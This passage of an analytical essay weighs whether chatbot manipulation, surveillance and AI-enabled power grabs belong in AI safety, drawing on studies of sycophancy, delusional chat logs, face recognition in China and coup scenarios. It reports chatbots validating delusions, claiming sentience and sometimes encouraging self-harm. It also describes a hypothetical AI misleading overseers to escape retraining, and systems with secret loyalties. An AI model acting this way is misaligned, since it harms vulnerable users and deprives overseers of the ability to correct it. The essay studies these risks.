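Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm only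 when they have noticed it.

But a company's training doesn't have to simply copy its users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which guides training by predicting which answers people would prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest didn't make harmfully deferential answers much more or less common. On this evidence, Anthropic's method doesn't strongly encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't remove it either.

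Together, these studies provide evidence that users reward validation, that training on their reactions changes a live product, and that stronger training of this kind produces manipulation in simulations. No published experiment has followed the whole process in a commercial chatbot, and Williams and colleagues note that some sycophancy may come from the text that models are first trained on.

### How often conversations distort judgement

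Sharma and colleagues also studied ordinary use in a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They called a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. A language model graded each conversation so researchers did not have to read private chats.

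The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). This category includes confirming delusions and making up information. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude more often caused the risk of false beliefs by validating what users already believed than by inventing falsehoods.

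These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had come to hold or act on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted in 0.018%. They consider both percentages lower bounds, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the grading could also overstate the rates. As with the search for rare suspects, when real cases are this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber them. The grader came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

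Between late 2024 and late 2025, problems became more common in the rated conversations, but the cause is unclear. New models may have contributed, people may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't track changes in a person's beliefs over months.

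### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some people have reportedly developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, some of whom had already appeared in the press. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

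A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. In 21.2% of the chatbot's messages, it found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient, and in 37.5%, that the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The researchers checked every message flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in just over half of these cases and encouraged or helped with it in about a tenth.

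These percentages describe severe cases and can't be applied to the average user. The participants volunteered because they believed they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A review of psychiatrists' notes that Moore and colleagues cite found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed, but it can't show how many of them would have become ill anyway. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow similar people with different levels of chatbot use over time.

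In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as they did otherwise. They also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, but the increase was smaller. These are correlations, and people who fall in love with a chatbot presumably want to keep talking to it whatever it replies. But a system trained to prolong conversations could exploit the pattern without information about its cause. Companion apps are an obvious place for this to happen, because their product is a relationship with the chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a study that found such apps used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. AI companies often say that they don't train their systems to increase the time people spend on them.

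### The case that this is an alignment failure

People who want to include manipulation in AI safety can argue that the field already studies this failure under another name. For example, the imaginary cleaning robot earned its reward by covering up messes. Suppose a chatbot's developer wants it to help people but rewards it for getting a thumbs-up. If the chatbot gets one by flattering a user's delusion, it exploits the same kind of gap between what the designer wanted and what the designer measured, though it tampers with a person's judgement rather than its own view of the room. Krueger and colleagues made this connection in 2020, when they called changing users to suit a recommender a "specification problem".

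Developers rely on human judgement to train and check their most capable systems. Williams and colleagues point to a study in which training on human evaluators' verdicts led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Even someone who takes a narrow view of AI safety, and cares only about catastrophic failures of alignment, therefore has reason to study how models learn to win approval they haven't earned.

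There is also no obviously better reward to use instead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system that can change people's preferences. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos but would come to want them if he saw some. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one. The table shows four of the objectives.

| Preferences the system serves | What it does with Bob | Main weakness |
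|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist, if it plans at least three steps ahead | It profits from changing him |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he started as one | It can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those he has at the end | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | It can ignore what he wanted before |
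| All those he might come to have, each of which must approve | Nothing | It may be too cautious to be useful |

None of the eight avoided both harmful influence and excessive caution. A company can still fix particular faults, as Meta could by putting less weight on hearts, but the general problem remains unsolved. It is partly philosophical, because somebody has to decide which version of a person the system should serve.

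A critic could correctly point out that this argument brings only unintended manipulation into the scope of AI safety. If a ministry trains a chatbot to spread propaganda and rewards it for every person it converts, the reward matches the ministry's wishes exactly. The same is true of a company that cares only about engagement.

In practice, negligence makes it hard to separate accidental manipulation from deliberate manipulation, and some research applies to both. A test that detects a chatbot exploiting gullible users works the same way whether the behaviour came from careless training or an executive's instruction. But a developer who manipulated people by accident has reason to run the test and fix the fault, while a ministry that did it on purpose can refuse to let anyone test its system. Countering deliberate propaganda therefore requires laws, outside investigators and political opposition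 as well as better training.

This argument applies to surveillance only when monitoring supplies data to a system trained for engagement or approval. Research on what a feed or chatbot should record about its users would count as AI safety, since those records help the system find people it can exploit. A camera network that tracks dissidents needs no misspecified reward and may never be used to change anyone's mind, so the case for including it has to rest on the power it gives its owner.

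## From surveillance to entrenched political power

A government that tracks dissidents with street cameras wrongs them, but few people would call that alone a catastrophe. It could become one if the cameras kept in power a government that would otherwise have fallen. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the worst case, stable totalitarianism, in which a regime forces its whole population to serve the state for millennia or forever.

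The argument that surveillance could lead there has five steps:

1. AI makes it cheap to monitor a whole population.
2. Monitoring exposes opponents before they can organise.
3. Automation lets a ruler replace the police, officials and soldiers who might refuse orders.
4. The regime survives the events that usually end dictatorships.
5. The loss of political freedom becomes permanent.

The claim about cost has the best support. At the prices assumed earlier, a language model could read a long file on each of a million people for about $40,000. The other claims need more evidence, because a government can know who its opponents are and still lose power.

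### Why past regimes did not last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such regimes survive. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In extracts published by the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or these regimes were brief by luck. If it is inherently short-lived, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if luck was the reason, later dictators could learn from the mistakes of earlier ones.

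Caplan argued that a regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last, and that contact with freer and richer countries makes future leaders doubt the system. A dictator could cut off that contact, but the country would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, since a world state would have no rivals to fall behind.

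*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds that AI could make rulers less dependent on other people. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to run the economy, and these people can refuse. AI systems that do these jobs could be loyal to a single person. A small group could then seize power without winning many people over, even in an established democracy, and later replace its own allies with AI too.

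Surveillance is only one part of Davidson and colleagues' argument. They point out that governments often have legal powers they can't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could monitor far more people and enforce neglected laws only against political opponents. Caplan's chapter explains why a regime might last, while Davidson and colleagues explain how a few people could acquire and run one. Neither work measures whether surveillance weakens opposition.

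### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) did measure it in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

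The researchers first asked whether local governments buy more of this technology after unrest. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself at other times. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using only the unrest that weather predicted. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, which left the researchers less freedom to pick convenient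 ones. The effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation was

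Unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × Weather + *c* × (AI × Weather) + other factors,

with AI, Weather and Unrest all measured in standard deviations from the average. They estimated *b* at about 0.92 and *c* at about −0.23. Where the police had an average stock of AI, one standard deviation of favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, about a quarter less. When police had bought more of both AI and cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The second result makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more technology and less protest.

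This is good evidence that face recognition can suppress some unrest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The basic estimate was only weakly statistically significant, but it became more significant when the researchers controlled for population. Although the weather varied randomly, AI purchases did not, so places that bought a lot of AI may also have changed in other ways. Censorship could hide some events, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The study counts local disturbances, few of which would have threatened the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

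Suppressing every local protest might even deprive a ruler of useful information. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials are doing. If the government silenced these protests, it would need another way to learn this, and surveillance might or might not provide one.

The study also found that the purchases helped the industry grow. Within two years of winning a contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and many of them were for commercial customers. Such contracts also made a company three times as likely to begin exporting. Repression in one country can therefore help pay for technology that other governments buy. However, the researchers found only 176 export deals, and sales records can't show whether the buyer's police used the software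 against protesters or whether it worked.

### Whether a ruler can do without people

A ruler who monitors the public can still be overthrown by soldiers or other elites. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed very few people. In 1967, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A ruler can also spy on senior officers, but whoever runs the spying then has the best information in the country and is well placed to plot a coup.

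Even close surveillance of the public may not save a regime. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited a dense network of informers, and fear of them discouraged opposition for decades. The government still fell in 1989. It knew a great deal about its opponents, but when the crowds grew large enough, its forces did not shoot them. Soldiers who could not refuse an order might have saved the government, but it is not clear that better face recognition would have.

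The argument therefore depends heavily on automation. *AI-tocracy* contains a small piece of evidence that automation has begun. A year after police departments bought face recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. But those departments still needed officers to make arrests.

Davidson and colleagues consider much more advanced systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy and can control robots that replace soldiers. In one of their scenarios, an army in a crisis hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict, so some of the robots follow illegal orders. This would be dangerous even if robots replaced only some of the soldiers, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions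 when the rest of the army did not intervene.

They expect armies to be cautious about such machines, but think competition between countries could overcome that caution. This is plausible, though commanders also have a strong interest in not making themselves unnecessary. No country has tested this yet, so nobody can say how strong this step of the argument is.

A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with robots from one company would no longer have to fear the soldiers, but would have to trust the people who trained, updated and repaired the robots. Davidson and colleagues discuss "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it. They think such loyalties could be very hard to detect, and that hackers might take over many machines at once if the machines shared the same flaws.

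A person who used AI to seize power might not be able to control it. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, a commenter argues that attempting such a coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup using deceptively misaligned systems might succeed only until the systems seized power. That outcome would be bad for everyone, but it would not be an entrenched human dictatorship.

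### How long such a regime could last

According to 80,000 Hours, some combination of foreign rivals, resistance at home and failed succession has brought down past totalitarian regimes. AI might help a regime overcome all three. A country far ahead of its rivals in AI might defeat them or frighten them into obedience. Surveillance might detect resistance movements early. 80,000 Hours also suggests that a dictator could give an AI system control of the army and police, with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs accidental changes to stored data, could help keep the system's goals from drifting.

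Earlier rulers had worse options for extending their lives. The profile mentions Chinese emperors who drank elixirs of immortality that probably contained poisons such as lead, and a president of Kazakhstan whose spending on life extension reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

No regime has ever made itself permanent, but this is fairly weak evidence against the argument, which is that AI would change the conditions under which earlier regimes fell. North Korea offers evidence for both sides. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, so a brutal government can manage succession for decades without AI, but eight decades is still far short of a thousand years. Davidson and colleagues add that if the rulers controlled only one country, other countries could prevent them from staying in power forever, unless those countries had agreed not to interfere.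 80,000 Hours acknowledges that new technology could also help opponents share information.

The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(permanent regime) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each step has a 50% chance, the combined probability is about 3%. At 30% each it is 0.2%, and at 80% each it is 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that modest differences in judgement can lead to very different conclusions. The estimate for each step should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. AI that could replace an army would probably also be excellent at monitoring people, so someone who assumes the first should raise their estimate of the second.

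Published estimates are rough. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan, as quoted by Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He described this as a guess and made it before modern AI.

People who find permanent rule far-fetched can still accept most of the argument, because only the existential version of the risk requires permanence. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and killed about a quarter of the population. A similar government kept in power for 40 years by surveillance and automation would do enormous harm, even if the country later recovered.

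### The case for more surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book that contains Caplan's chapter, later described the opposite danger, that a world with too little surveillance might not survive its own inventions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back.

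Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the imagined world, governments could not remove the ingredients from every home, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would rediscover it. A few people would want to destroy a city, even if almost nobody else did.

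The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

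- *Limited preventive policing:* states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- *Limited global governance:* no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- *Diverse motives:* many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to change people's motives enough to help. If a weapon were easy to make from common materials, the remaining solution would be to watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone who started making it. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, worn around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and report suspicious activity to human officers. If this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less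 than 1% of global output.

The claim is conditional, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, though readers often take it as a plea for mass surveillance. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper, he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. He does claim that the possibility of a black ball is one real reason for such surveillance, and that this reason grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable.

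The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes two of the assumptions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development may not have to continue. The number of such people makes a large difference. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and a system that stopped 99% of them would still miss 80, each able to destroy a city. If the figure were one in 100 million, there would be only 80 such people, and the same system would probably miss one or none.

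False alarms would be a serious problem too. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people, the same rate as in the earlier example of a government searching for suspects, it would flag eight million of them, about a thousand for every real plotter. A system that looked for people assembling weapons should raise fewer false alarms than one that guessed at intentions. But even a much better system could do great harm, because Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

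Surveillance of citizens also does little to protect against dangerous technology held by governments. Bostrom considers a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. He concludes that stronger domestic control might make that danger worse, since modern wars have relied on states' power to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

### Who controls the watchers

Bostrom acknowledges that a system able to stop every terrorist could also protect a despot from rebellion. The proposed remedy for dangerous states is stronger global governance, but Caplan feared world government more than any other institution. He thought that exaggerated fears of disaster might become the excuse for creating one, and that unification could prove a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom also recognises this risk. If a harmful ideology captured a world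 government, nobody outside it could show that there was a better way to live.

Waiting until a black ball appears would avoid building the surveillance system unnecessarily, but Bostrom argues that building it would take many years, while the warning might last only days. One compromise is to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this would be risky even if nobody intended to activate the system. But a project begun calmly might be safer than one begun in a panic after an attack.

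Bostrom suggests reducing the danger through "structured transparency", which means designing a system so that each user learns only what they need to know. For example, software could check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences without telling the police anything about ordinary customers. If an order matched, the system would reveal the buyer's name only after a judge, the police and an independent inspector each entered a separate cryptographic key, so no single official could use it to look up a political opponent.

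This would offer protection against a corrupt police officer, but much less against a government that had taken over the courts and the inspectorate, because it would then control all the keys. A government could also order the engineers to change the software. Bostrom says there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

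Narrower monitoring is safer because a bad government would inherit less ability to watch people. Bostrom's more modest proposals include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling the machines to anyone. A ruler could learn very little about political opponents from a record of who ordered which DNA. These measures would not stop a weapon made from glass and batteries, but nobody knows of such a weapon. Until there is evidence that one is coming, the narrow measures look like a much better tradeoff than making everyone wear a camera.

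The same worry came up in the replies to *Ideological engineering and social control* in 2017. One commenter argued that if people could engineer a pandemic in a basement, the state would have to watch for suspicious orders of laboratory equipment, and the public would have to live with the risk of governments misusing their power. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a government can monitor laboratory equipment without monitoring its critics.

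### What this would bring into AI safety

If the argument for entrenchment holds, it covers surveillance that helps rulers avoid removal. A national face-recognition network would qualify if it supplied data to automated police under one leader's command and no court could shut it down. A thief who stole hospital records or a shop that sold its customers' purchase histories to an advertiser would seriously breach privacy, but neither would make any government harder to remove. Selling location data to a security agency falls somewhere in between, because the agency could combine the data with other records to build a system that covers most of the population.

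It is harder to say whether this argument covers the city-wide camera network in a working democracy. That depends on how likely a later government is to use the network against the voters and judges who can now restrict it, and on how hard the network would be to dismantle.

Even someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophic risks would have reason to include this kind of surveillance. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI-enabled coups are possible whether or not researchers learn to align AI systems, so the usual focus on alignment would not be enough.

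Even so, some of the remedies are familiar technical work. Davidson and colleagues want developers to test models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to divide control of it among several officials. Dividing control of surveillance systems in the same way would make it harder for one person to turn them against the public, and legislators could require this before an agency buys such a system.

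## From manipulation to loss of human control

A dictator who uses AI to stay in power is still a human ruler, but manipulation could also lead to a future in which no human has effective control. Writers have proposed three ways this might happen. An AI system with its own goals might mislead the people who could correct it. A society's judgement might decline, without anyone planning it, until it can no longer manage the technology. Or powerful organisations might manipulate the few people who work on AI safety, leaving everyone less protected against dangerous systems.

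### An AI that misleads its overseers

Developers who find a serious fault in an AI system can usually retrain it or switch it off. If retraining would stop the system from reaching its goals, it has a reason to convince them that nothing is wrong. This argument assumes that a system with such goals could arise, that it could influence the people responsible for it, and that they would have no other way to find out the truth.

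Steinhardt's earlier post *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* gives a reason to take the first assumption seriously. Steinhardt reasons that if an ability would improve a model's score in training, it will probably appear in later models even if current ones show little sign of it. Deception is one such ability, because fooling a supervisor can raise the score as much as doing the work. Steinhardt also worries about a second ability, choosing among very different actions by their long-term consequences. A model with only the first ability might bluff about an unfinished task, while a model with both could consider how its answers today affect whether anyone retrains it next month.

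The 2023 forum post that accused safety researchers of neglecting privacy addresses the second assumption. It argues that personal data gives an AI a better model of the people it is trying to deceive. It adds that data is hard to take back because companies keep copies for legal reasons or lose track of them. A company under pressure from competitors might train its AI on private records that it had so far only stored. A far more capable AI could build its own central database by setting up shell companies to buy records or by breaking into data centres.

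The author suggests that people run AI models on their own devices, encrypt their files, and keep the keys themselves so that no company holds a readable copy. The author concedes that these measures would help little against an AI that attacks people directly, since it would not need to deceive them.

The post also contains a reason to doubt that personal data makes the crucial difference. It points out that people with only a crude picture of others' minds have persuaded them to kill, and even to kill themselves in large numbers. If a crude picture is enough for that, a more detailed one may add little. This fits the experiments in which personalisation added less than half a point to a chatbot's effect. Data might matter more for choosing targets. In the simulation with an AI therapist, for example, the model used profiles to find the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement.

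An AI would most need to mislead the engineers who test it and the managers who decide whether to release it. Many of them probably talk to it all day. It can learn how they think from their questions and corrections, so encrypting their private photographs would remove only a small part of the information it has about them.

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes banning certain training data so that models do not learn about human weaknesses. The ban would cover general knowledge about people as well as data on individuals. But novels, history books and psychology textbooks are full of human weaknesses, and a model trained without texts about loneliness would be worse at helping a lonely person. Models can also learn weaknesses from users' reactions, as the simulated therapist did, so developers would have to restrict training on feedback too.

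Even if an AI could influence its overseers, it might not be able to control what they do. The 10-point shifts in the persuasion experiments occurred among paid strangers discussing politics, whereas an engineer who suspects a system can test it. If each attempt to talk one manager out of a safety check has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If three managers must all agree to skip the check, and each judges separately, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and 20 attempts have about a 2% chance.

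That protection is weaker if the managers all rely on the same report, especially one that the AI wrote. Whatever convinces the first manager will then probably convince the other two. According to Lawfare's summary of the research, AI persuasion works by presenting factual claims, which can be effective even when false. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption. Overseers who have their own measurements can reject a false claim however well the AI presents it, but those who can't follow the system's work without its help are much less able to do so.

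All the definitions of AI safety compared earlier cover work on this danger. The danger gives the field a strong reason to study manipulation of overseers and a weaker one to study privacy. A rule that stops shops from selling purchase histories may be good, but it would do little to stop an AI from misleading its own developers.

### A slow decline in collective judgement

Public judgement could get worse even if no AI has hidden goals. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen if software for changing minds improved faster than people's defences against it. Kokotajlo expected that progress would probably be slow and defences would improve too, so the likely result was "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology means a society's ability to work out what is true.

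Kokotajlo gave two historical parallels: the printing press as a partial cause of the Thirty Years War, and radio as a partial cause of twentieth-century totalitarianism. These show that a new medium can contribute to enormous harm. But in both cases societies recovered and kept the medium, so the parallels offer little support for the idea that the damage would be permanent.

A modest decline could still matter if it came at a bad time. Kokotajlo was concerned with the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the danger from AI, and which might come well before any AI took power. If governments had only five years to agree on limits for dangerous systems, ten years of unusually bad public debate could make them miss the chance, even if debate later improved. In the comments, one reader suggested that AI persuasion might make existing ideologies harder to leave,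 so that people on different sides would share fewer trusted sources. The reader compared this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when some people refused vaccines partly because they distrusted public health advice. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the safety researcher Beth Barnes, leaves open whether powerful persuasion is a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or just one of the ways the world might change over the next decade or two. Barnes suspected the larger danger might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people were not "philosophically competent" enough to handle persuasive AI well.

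For example, a father might ask a loyal AI assistant to give him the best arguments for his political views and teach those views to his children. The assistant does this patiently for 15 years and never lies. Nobody has lost control of it, but the family has become less able to discover when its views are wrong. If most families did the same, a country could have perfectly obedient AI and still find it very hard to correct its own mistakes.

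Even people who want good information might accept too much of what a chatbot tells them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesizes that training chatbots to be useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's epistemic vigilance. This term, from work by Dan Sperber and colleagues, describes the mental checks people use to decide whom to believe. For instance, someone who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, but a language model can be just as fluent about a tax rule it has invented. If correct, the hypothesis would help explain the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people seemed more willing to follow an AI assistant than an expert.

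### From bad judgement to lasting loss of control

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the review of AI safety papers discussed earlier, has tried to connect such gradual damage to existential risk. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very capable AI causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones. In the latter, smaller harms interact and weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights, none of which would have to threaten humanity by itself.

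*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a loss might be permanent. People influence economies, governments and culture partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI took over most of these roles, governments and companies could do well while giving less weight to what people wanted. This could happen without any AI planning it, and losing influence over one institution would make it harder to keep influence over the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could pay for AI-made media that defended the arrangement, and voters who believed it would not ask for new laws.

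For AI manipulation to end human control for good, a society would have to lose nearly all of its ability to correct false beliefs. Suppose that each year a society adopts 10 serious false beliefs and corrects half of the ones it holds. The number it holds settles at 10 / 0.5 = 20. If AI persuasion raises the number adopted to 12 and lowers the share corrected to 40%, the total settles at 12 / 0.4 = 30. The society is worse off, but it is still correcting its mistakes. It might lose nearly all of that ability if some of the false beliefs made people distrust courts, journalists and scientists.

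Kokotajlo's modest forecast resembles the move from 20 to 30, while the accumulative argument requires the damage to cause further damage. This can happen, because people who stop trusting newspapers are also less likely to read the corrections. But it may stop at some point. A government that believes its own propaganda about the harvest will still run out of bread, and people will notice. Errors about the distant effects of AI are more worrying because they might produce no obvious failure until late.

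Defenders of the argument can reply that past corrections came partly from people whom rulers could not ignore, such as soldiers and factory workers. If AI replaces those people, bread shortages may not change what the government does. This is a serious reply, but it depends mainly on AI replacing human labour. Manipulation makes the loss of control harder to notice and oppose, but would probably not cause it alone.

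Some writers therefore call manipulation an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely even if it doesn't cause one directly. If manipulation raised the chance of such a catastrophe from 10% to 11%, fully preventing that effect would be as valuable as removing a separate 1% risk. Someone with a narrow view of AI safety could accept this reasoning but would need evidence that manipulation adds the extra percentage point. No published experiment provides that evidence, because researchers have measured individual opinions over months, not whether societies correct their mistakes.

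### Influence on the people working on AI safety

The other forum post from 2023, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, is about a much smaller target, the AI safety community. It argues that intelligence agencies or large technology companies could disrupt the community by manipulating its members. The community is small, and some members want to pause AI development, which would threaten an industry worth trillions of dollars and an important source of national power. If the community became divided or discredited, fewer people would be working to prevent a catastrophe.

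A "clown attack", in the writer's terms, discredits an idea by making low-status people its most visible supporters. Someone could get the public to ignore a report on government surveillance, without censoring or refuting it, by having cranks share it everywhere so that respectable people felt embarrassed to bring it up. The writer's main example is the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which many people came to associate with right-wing conspiracy theorists. According to the writer, fear of losing status stops people from even thinking about an idea, so the victims do not notice the attack.

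The writer is more than 70% confident that such attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies in particular use them deliberately, and more than 90% confident that the human brain is highly vulnerable to them.

A platform could use AI to discover techniques like this one. It could use the bandit algorithms described earlier to show different combinations of posts to different groups, measure how their behaviour changed and keep whatever worked. It would not need a psychological theory, and it could try far more ideas than a university department that has to recruit volunteers. Once a technique had worked on many people, the platform could use it on someone with similar traits. The writer thinks the measurements could include how fast people scroll past a post, small movements of the face and changes in heart rate.

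Experiments like these would need data on millions of people in a setting the experimenter controls. The writer therefore suspects only five large technology companies and a few agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA). They would have to work in secret, because people would not supply the data if they knew its purpose. The writer concludes that the technology has probably existed for years.

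Despite this, the writer denies that "cognitive warfare" is a new existential risk. The writer argues that social control by AI matters mainly because it could interfere with alignment work or encourage governments to speed up AI development, and that it must not take attention away from AI safety. Although the writer accuses the field of neglect in the title, the writer asks safety researchers to protect themselves, not to make manipulation their main subject.

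### What the evidence for clown attacks supports

The post mixes well-documented facts with guesses about what secret organisations are doing. The table separates its main steps.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Governments have run huge surveillance programmes in secret | Documented, notably by the files that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA |
| Platforms run experiments on their users | Documented, including by the companies themselves |
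| People avoid ideas that they associate with ridiculous supporters | Plausible, but the post gives examples and no measurements |
| Someone has searched behavioural data for ways to suppress ideas | Inferred from means and motive |
| Governments commonly use clown attacks on purpose | Inferred, mainly from how certain ideas lost respectability |
| Someone will use such methods against AI safety researchers | A forecast |

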